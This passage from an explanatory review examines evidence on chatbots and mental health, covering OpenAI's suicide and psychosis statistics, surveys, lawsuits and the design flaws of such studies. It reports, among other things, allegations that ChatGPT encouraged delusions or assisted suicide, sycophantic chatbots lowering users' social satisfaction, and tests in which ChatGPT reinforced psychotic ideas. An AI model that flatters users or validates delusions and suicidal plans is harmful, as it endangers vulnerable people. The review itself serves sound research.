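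OpenAI's estimate is about what one would expect if ChatGPT users were no more suicidal than other adults, plans lasted about a month, and everyone with a plan told ChatGPT. These assumptions may not hold, and the comparison is inexact, because many people tell nobody about their plans, most users live outside the United States, and OpenAI counts intent as well as planning. Under different assumptions, the same 0.15% could mean that users are at much higher or much lower risk than other people.

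The figures for psychosis are just as hard to compare. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly one person in 300 has schizophrenia, almost five times OpenAI's 0.07%. But schizophrenia can last for decades, while OpenAI counts people who show signs of psychosis or mania in a particular week.

A weekly figure also cannot show how many people are affected in a year. If 1.5 million users show signs of suicidal planning each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 1.5 million, if they are the same people every week, to 78 million, if they are different people each week.

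Researchers need a comparison group to measure excess risk. Suppose they followed 100,000 adults who had started using a chatbot and 100,000 similar adults who had not. If 900 people in the first group and 800 in the second attempted suicide within a year, the estimated excess would be 100 people. If the researchers counted only the chatbot users, it would look as if chatbots might be responsible for all 900.

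It would be hard to find similar enough groups of chatbot users and non-users, since people may start using a chatbot because they are becoming ill. A company releasing a safer model could solve this problem by randomly choosing which users get it first. If those users then had fewer crises than the others, the old model was probably contributing to some crises. Researchers would ideally count crises from medical records, because a new model might change what people write without changing how they feel. This experiment would compare two chatbots, so it would not show the effect of having no chatbot.

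### Are people who use chatbots more depressed?

Surveys can compare symptoms of depression in people who use chatbots a lot and people who don't. In January 2026, a survey of more than 20,000 American adults found that 10.3% used generative AI every day, according to Particle.news. If daily users are more depressed, their AI use could be causing the depression, or depression could be leading them to use AI more, as with loneliness.

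If depressed people tend to use chatbots more, depression can be considerably more common among users even when chatbots have no effect on mental health. For example, if 200 of 1,000 adults are depressed, and 15% of them use a chatbot daily compared with 10% of the others, there will be 110 daily users, 30 of them depressed. That is 27% of daily users, compared with 19% of everyone else. Researchers usually adjust for age, income and education, but this would not remove the difference if depression itself leads people to chatbots.

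EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says* cites a survey of 499 American adults who had an ongoing mental health condition and had used language models. Almost half of them used chatbots for mental health support.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 adults who had recent mental health problems and had turned to AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving clinical care. Their most common reason for using AI was that they did not want to burden other people. Psychologists have linked feeling like a burden with suicidal thoughts, so it could make a person both suicidal and more likely to confide in a chatbot.

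People in this survey who had considered suicide in the past year reported more harmful behaviour by chatbots, and more reliance on them, than other respondents did. Chatbots may respond worse to people at greater risk, but these people also raise dangerous subjects more often, which gives chatbots more chances to respond badly.

### What is known about adolescents?

Many teenagers discuss their mental health with chatbots, but there is much less evidence on whether these conversations affect their mental health. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 13% of Americans under 18 have used chatbots for mental health advice, compared with 22% of adults. About 20% of young people have a diagnosed mental health condition, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*. Any chatbot popular with teenagers will therefore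 have many users with mental health conditions, whatever its effects.

In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenage users. They spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The average is reassuring about typical teenagers, but any serious harm is more likely among the few heavy users. The figures also don't show how many teenagers are in crisis.

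On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published tests of ChatGPT for Teens, which is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. OpenAI replied that the alerts can take hours to start working and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. If that is right, the number of alerts would not reliably show how many teenagers are in crisis.

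In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18 within a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025). Researchers could use this change to study the chatbot's effects by comparing the mental health of its teenage users before and after the change with that of similar teenagers who had never used it. The comparison would understate any effect if many of the Character.AI users moved to another chatbot.

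### What clinicians and support groups report

More than 100 clinicians described their experiences to The New York Times for a report published in January 2026, and their accounts were mostly negative. Some were treating patients as if they had an addiction, according to Becker's Behavioral Health. Clinicians who had seen a striking case had more reason to take part, and the total doesn't show how many other patients they had treated. One forensic psychiatrist did give a rate, two of about 30 people she had evaluated the previous year, but the people forensic psychiatrists evaluate are very different from ordinary chatbot users.

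Larger surveys of clinicians have mostly asked about patients' use of chatbots. The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists online in April 2026. According to Particle.news' *Psychologists Report Widespread Patient Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, 77% had patients who had discussed using chatbots for purposes such as emotional support, diagnosis or companionship. JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* describes a survey with only 97 responses, in which a third of respondents had met patients who used AI for their mental health. Neither figure is a rate of harm, because both also cover patients who found a chatbot helpful.

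The Human Line Project collects cases from the people affected. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian, founded it in 2025 after a relative was hospitalized. When he first asked for other people's stories, he received ten replies in a week, six of which described hospital stays or deaths after conversations with chatbots, according to The Logic. The project's support group later had about 400 vetted members, and about 20 people attended each meeting, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*.

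These numbers show that more than a handful of people have had such experiences, but they don't measure how common the experiences are, because members have to hear about the group and decide to contact it. One man joined after reading about Brisson in a news article, according to the Pulitzer Center. More publicity would bring in more members even if the number of new cases stayed the same.

News reports have the same weakness. The New York Times counted nearly 50 crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* describes a study of 71 news articles about 36 cases. The articles focused on suicides and hospital stays and often blamed the chatbot on limited evidence. Because there were about two articles for every case, readers can also easily overestimate the number of cases from the amount of coverage.

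### Deaths and lawsuits

Families and former users have brought more than a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, and a California court has combined some of the mental health cases into a single proceeding. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June that several US states had subpoenaed the company over user safety. Florida sued OpenAI that month, and eight more state attorneys general sued on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

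The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Their complaints say that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and that it assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and that the first filings in such cases often leave out important circumstances. The claims are partly about how OpenAI described its product, so the states might win without establishing how many people ChatGPT harmed.

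Chat logs are the main evidence in many of these cases, but some are more complete than others. A complaint may quote only the worst messages from months of conversation. A full log would show how often, if ever, the chatbot also urged the person to get help.

Even a long chat log can leave questions unanswered, as in the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American. After she died, her best friend thought to look for her ChatGPT history. Rottenberg had first asked the chatbot for help with recipes and fitness, and later used it as a therapist called Harry, with instructions she had found on Reddit. Her mother told CrisisTalk that Rottenberg had told the chatbot she was going to kill herself after Thanksgiving. She had a human therapist at the time but had not confided in the therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*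 (2026).

Confiding in a chatbot may have made it easier for her to hide her plans from people who could have stepped in, or she might have told nobody even if she'd had no chatbot. We can't tell which from the log, but it shows that the chatbot received a warning that no one else did.

### People who credit a chatbot with helping them

Some users say that a chatbot stopped them from hurting themselves. One person told the makers of the chatbot Ash that they had felt so low one morning that they wanted to cut themselves, but "after talking with her I felt much better and the urge went away". The urge might have passed anyway, so this account is no better evidence of a chatbot's effect than an account of harm is.

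Stamatis and colleagues counted this conversation as one of only three in which Ash failed to provide crisis resources to someone at risk of self-harm. By the usual safety standard, the chatbot made a mistake, but the user was grateful for the conversation. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, the more serious people's problems were, the less they wanted a chatbot to refer them to crisis services. That doesn't make referral wrong, since people in danger may not want the help they need, but those most at risk might stop using a chatbot that only gives out a phone number.

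Lawsuits and news reports almost never include cases like the Ash user's, because there is no death to investigate. Accounts from satisfied users leave out the people who died. Counting the stories on each side therefore would not show whether chatbots prevent more suicides than they contribute to.

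## What can a short laboratory study show, and what does it miss?

Short experiments isolate causes well, but they can't show whether a change lasts or builds up. Researchers can also learn almost nothing from them about harms that affect one user in thousands. Longer studies solve some of these problems but add others, mainly because people choose how much to use a chatbot.

### What short experiments do well

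In a short experiment, researchers can change one thing and hold the rest constant. Costello and colleagues removed the qualities of their debunking chatbot one at a time and found that it persuaded people mostly through facts. Rathje and colleagues separated the effects of one-sided facts from those of validation. A year-long survey could not have isolated these effects, because in ordinary use chatbots offer facts, praise and warmth together.

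Short sessions also have practical advantages. Few people drop out, and researchers can check that everyone followed the instructions. Researchers can also test a harmful chatbot and correct its claims minutes later, whereas exposing people to one for a month would be hard to justify. If they find an immediate effect, they can look for it in a longer trial.

### Small effects and rare harms

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. In a simple comparison of two equal-sized groups, reaching 80% takes about 15.7/d² people per group, where d is the effect size.

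In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, sycophancy reduced people's satisfaction with their social lives by 0.20 standard deviations. Detecting that effect takes about 390 people per group (15.7/0.20²). In the British trial by Kirk and colleagues, emotional health differed by 0.06 standard deviations between personal and political conversations, and detecting that difference takes about 4,360 people per group.

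Kirk and colleagues detected the effect with only about 1,000 people per group because they had measured everyone's health at the start. If starting scores account for two thirds of the variation in final scores, as the published interval roughly implies, the number needed falls by two thirds, to about 1,450 per group, so their trial was still somewhat small for detecting the effect.

Small studies miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. With 50 people per group, a difference must reach about 0.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2, every significant result in the right direction will be at least double the true size. Very large studies, by contrast, can detect effects too small to matter. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a trial of a well-being app for students, reports a statistically significant effect on loneliness with a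 standardised coefficient of just −0.03.

Rare harms are much harder to study. In the two British trials, about 3,500 people talked to a chatbot at least once, and they could press a button to stop and report harm. They used it only for technical problems. But even if a chatbot seriously harmed 0.09% of people, there would be roughly a 5% chance of seeing no case among 3,500. A study of that size that finds no cases therefore can't rule out a rate near 0.09%, which would be about a million of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users.

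That million is not an estimate of how many people chatbots harm, and the true number could be far lower. To rule out a rate above one in 100,000, researchers would need about 300,000 participants without any cases. The calculation assumes that participants resemble ordinary users, but nearly half of those studied had only one conversation, and the rest talked for five to ten minutes a day.

### Minutes compared with months

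Short studies overstate effects that depend on novelty. In the British trial, warm chatbots lost more than half of their lead in engagement over the month. Developers who train chatbots on ratings of single conversations will therefore overestimate how much people want warmth in the long run.

Other effects grow over time, so a short study understates them. On a 100-point scale of comfort with disclosing things to the chatbot, people assigned to personal conversations scored 4 points higher after one week than people who discussed politics. After four weeks, the gap was 9 points.

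The benefits of chatbot treatment may fade. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 32 trials in which chatbots reduced depression and anxiety in the short term but had no significant long-term effect. Most of the trials followed people for eight weeks or less, so the evidence that the benefits fade is limited.

To find what a short study misses, researchers need to measure people repeatedly and again after they stop using the chatbot, and they need a comparison group. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots, found several effects that grew with each session by similar amounts in every group. If researchers had followed only people with a personalised chatbot, they might have wrongly attributed these effects to personalisation.

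### Compared with what?

The choice of comparison group can change the apparent size of an effect, or even its direction.

| Comparison group | What the difference measures | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Everything that comes with using one, including attention and a daily task | Crediting the chatbot's replies with the benefit of attention and routine |
| Neutral chatbot | What agreement or warmth adds | Assuming that a chatbot worse than the neutral one is worse than nothing |
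| Opposing chatbot | The gap between agreeing and disagreeing | Attributing the whole gap to agreement |
| Another person | How the chatbot compares with that person | Assuming that a result for a stranger holds for a friend |

Conlon and Schwardmann compared chatbot users with people who had no conversation and found the opposite of what most experts expected. In therapy trials, by contrast, chatbots tend to look better when their users are compared with people on a waiting list than with an active control group.

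The best solution is to include several comparison groups and ask them all the same questions. Ibrahim and colleagues had a group with no chatbot, but its members did not complete the weekly surveys that covered satisfaction with other people, so the group could not serve as a comparison for that outcome.

It is also becoming hard to find people who don't use chatbots. *Tailored to you* reports a survey in which more than half of British adults said they used AI daily. If people in a trial's "no chatbot" group keep using ChatGPT, the trial will understate the effect of chatbots.

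One way around this problem is to ask existing users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported more in-person contact (0.18 SD). Two weeks after the trial ended, that group was still less lonely than the one-day group.

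Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, not for company. About 8% of those who gave it up for two weeks mentioned, when describing their social lives, that they turned to people for help or interaction they would otherwise have sought from AI. This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use of a general assistant replaces some human contact. Trials that add a few minutes of chatbot conversation to people's lives could easily miss this.

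But stopping may not simply reverse the effect of starting, since people who lose a familiar tool have to improvise for a while. The trial included only people willing to stop for $40 a week, which excludes those who would find it hardest. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus, compared with $5.71 for the other group. The money might have paid for some of the extra socialising, although neither mood nor general well-being improved detectably.

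### Guessing what the researchers want

Demand effects usually exaggerate a result, because participants who guess the hypothesis try to help confirm it. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) tested how large these effects could get by deliberately changing what participants believed the researchers wanted. The resulting answers set bounds within which an undistorted answer should lie. Across 11 standard tasks, these bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations.

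*Demand effects in survey experiments* reports tests with more than 12,000 people in which telling participants the researchers' aim did not change the results. A recent review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), concludes that good design normally deals with them.

Demand effects are therefore unlikely to explain the largest effects of sycophancy. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a demand effect of 0.13 standard deviations is only 0.2 points, while the differences in the experiments on quarrels were one to two points. But the same demand effect would be larger than the whole reduction in loneliness that Zhao and colleagues found. Their participants knew they had given up AI and could easily guess why the researchers were asking about their friends.

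Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by asking the comparison group to stop as well, though only for a day. Researchers can also hide the purpose of a study, or ask about loneliness only at the end, as De Freitas and colleagues did in one experiment. Even with these precautions, participants told to stop for two weeks could still guess something about the study's purpose.

### Paid participants and assigned topics

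Many of these studies recruit through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, participants earned $1.10 to work on a number puzzle and typically finished in 5.4 minutes. The puzzle is a fair test of reasoning, but it involves none of the distress or curiosity that keeps someone talking to a chatbot. Such studies may therefore understate the effects on people who are deeply involved in a conversation.

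Assigned topics can instead exaggerate effects. Ibrahim and colleagues chose 16 topics on which agreement could do harm, which was sensible for detecting an effect but would overstate the average across ordinary conversations. When Velez and colleagues let people choose their own subjects, hidden persuasion had almost no effect. To estimate the effects of ordinary use, researchers need to let people bring their own problems when they choose.

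Paid participants might also have a chatbot do the study for them, which would make the groups with and without a chatbot less distinct. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) linked 408 people's ChatGPT histories to their records on Prolific. It found that few submissions involved AI and that most of those came from a small number of people. But the 408 came from a pool of 2,884, most of whom did not share their histories, and anyone who had cheated had good reason not to.

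### What people say about themselves

Two weeks after the trial by Zhao and colleagues, people who had given up AI for two weeks reported using it less than the comparison group did (0.43 SD), but ChatGPT's records showed no significant difference. Only 326 participants shared those records, so the analysis could have missed a real difference. Participants may also have reported how much they intended to use AI rather than how much they actually used it. A similar distortion in reports of loneliness would be harder to detect because there is no usage log to check them against.

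A measure based on one question is also noisy. If half the variation in the answers is random error, a true effect of 0.20 will look like 0.14, and detecting it will take twice as many people. Longer questionnaires reduce this error, though they may miss a brief change in mood.

Researchers can also observe what people do. In the British trial, people who stayed to say goodbye to the chatbot had rated their sadness about losing it 66 out of 100, compared with 36 for those who left at once. This suggests the single question about sadness measured something real. But behaviour can also be ambiguous. Many people stayed to say goodbye to the coldest version too, perhaps out of politeness, and 16% of them felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version.

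### Drop-out and long lists of outcomes

Drop-out can bias a result in either direction, depending on who leaves. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the main trial, compared with 74% of the one-day group, who had less money to gain by staying. The whole benefit would disappear if the 43 people who left the two-week group ended up 0.7 standard deviations lonelier than those who stayed, while those who left the one-day group were no different from those who stayed. That gap would be large, but it's possible if people quit because they were miserable without AI.

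Statistical corrections for dropout help only if researchers know enough about who dropped out. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It links sustained companion use to lower well-being. The researchers adjusted the results for each person's estimated chance of returning, but they couldn't directly measure how the missing 63% were doing. Paying people to answer a short final survey, even after they have quit the rest of the study, would be better than a correction.

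Testing many outcomes makes false positives more likely. Zhao and colleagues corrected for this in most of their analyses but not in the main test of loneliness, because they had registered it as a separate prediction. That test gave p = 0.028. If loneliness counts as one of three main outcomes, the simplest strict correction triples this to 0.084, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also used a more complex analysis than they had planned, though they report that the planned one gave similar results. The finding is credible enough to justify a larger trial, but it could still be a false positive.

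### Artificial prompts and automatic raters

In many safety tests, researchers, not users, write the messages sent to a chatbot, then judge its replies. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* reports one such test, in which every version of ChatGPT gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies to psychotic messages at an unacceptable rate. The result shows that the failure can happen, but not how often, because few real conversations consist of messages written to provoke it.

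Artificial prompts are usually short, which can also make chatbots look safer than they are. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, give the example of a person who mentions depressive thoughts ten times. In one conversation this may be curiosity, but over ten weekly conversations it may be a sign of a worsening illness. A test of a single conversation can't distinguish the two.

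Instead of running a laboratory study, researchers can analyse conversations people have already had with chatbots. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who exported their complete histories. They were paid volunteers from an online work platform, so they don't represent their countries, but they had asked about things that concerned them.

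Researchers can't read 200,000 conversations by hand, so they often have a language model rate them. Random errors in the ratings usually make differences between groups harder to detect. Systematic errors, such as scoring a warm tone as agreement, can create a false difference. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their automatic ratings correlated strongly with those of human assistants, even within each version of the chatbot. The correlation within versions matters because a rater could distinguish flattering chatbots from neutral ones and still be poor at ranking conversations with the same chatbot.

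Automatic ratings are less reliable for judging a user's state of mind, since someone may feel hopeless without ever mentioning it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models that infer psychological traits from text are at best weak approximations unless researchers validate them carefully.

### Products that change before the results appear

Ibrahim and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-4o between January and April 2026. OpenAI had replaced it with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). The results may overstate the effects of newer chatbots that flatter less, or understate the effects of those that remember more about their users. Researchers can limit this problem by studying a property such as warmth and then measuring how much of it new models have, as Kirk and colleagues did with 100 models.

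Researchers can also study what happens when a product changes. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) found that posts about emotional engagement with ChatGPT began to rise in May 2024, shortly after the release of GPT-4o and long before the subject attracted much public attention. The timing suggests that the release may have contributed, but everyone got the model at about the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) compares reviews of different versions of Character.AI without following individual users, so different people may have written the reviews of each version.

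A staggered release solves part of this problem. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada an AI writing tool eleven weeks before users in Australia got it. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared how petitions changed in the two groups of countries. Suppose a chatbot company did the same, and average loneliness scores fell from 40 to 38 in the countries that got a new model first and from 41 to 40 in the countries that had to wait. The estimated effect would be a one-point reduction, provided loneliness would have changed equally in both groups without the new model.

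No one seems to have used a staggered release to study a chatbot's effect on loneliness, and such a study would need a very large sample. If only one person in ten used the new model, an effect of 0.20 on each user would average out to 0.02 across the population. Detecting that would take about 39,000 people per group.

### Why longer is not always better

During a year-long trial, people have time to use the chatbot more or less than asked, switch products, become lonely or find partners. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, heavy use was linked to loneliness, but participants chose how much to chat. A longer trial would leave more room for such choices.

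Researchers can keep the comparison fair by analysing participants in the groups they were assigned to, whatever they did afterwards. The result then shows something narrower, such as the effect of asking people to chat for five minutes a day. It doesn't show what happens to someone who chooses to chat for three hours. Assigning people to chat for three hours a day wouldn't show this either, because chatting as a paid task differs from chatting out of habit.

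Trials that ask people to stop or cut down avoid some of this difficulty because they start from people's own habits, but some comparisons within them are not randomized. Zhao and colleagues found that, relative to the comparison group, loneliness fell more among longer-term ChatGPT users who stopped than among newer users who stopped. People's usual daily time on AI made no detectable difference. Years of use may change people's routines, but early adopters probably differ from later ones in other ways too.

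### Linking conversations to people's lives

Researchers learn most from chat logs when they can link them to surveys or medical records. European data protection law gives people a right to obtain their own data. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 users used that right to get their chat histories, donated them and completed a survey about their use. They received $5 for the conversations and $2 for the survey.

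People who donate their chat logs differ from typical users. In *The Rise of AI Companions*, people with lower well-being and those who disclosed more to the chatbot were more likely to donate their chats, while the heaviest users were less likely to. Donated logs may therefore make users look unhappier than they are and leave out some of the most intensive use. The 19 people studied by Moore and colleagues were a far more selective group, since all had reported harm.

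Medical records could show what happened to people who stopped answering surveys. In the study of psychiatric patients' chat logs that UCSF (2026) is planning with Stanford, the researchers also hope to find warning signs of a crisis that companies could build into safeguards. They would need records from other consenting users to learn how often the same signs appear in people who stay well.

Companies hold far more data than any research team can collect, but outsiders can seldom check what the companies report. MIT Media Lab's *We still don't know how people are really using AI* describes the AI Observatory, an attempt to fill this gap by combining seven sets of conversations that users agreed to share. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) proposed that companies let researchers analyse data in "clean rooms", secure systems that the data cannot leave.

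The European Union may soon require OpenAI to give researchers some access to ChatGPT data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's duties include an annual independent audit and access for approved researchers who study systemic risks. Because the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, it isn't yet clear whether those researchers will be able to study conversations about loneliness or suicide.
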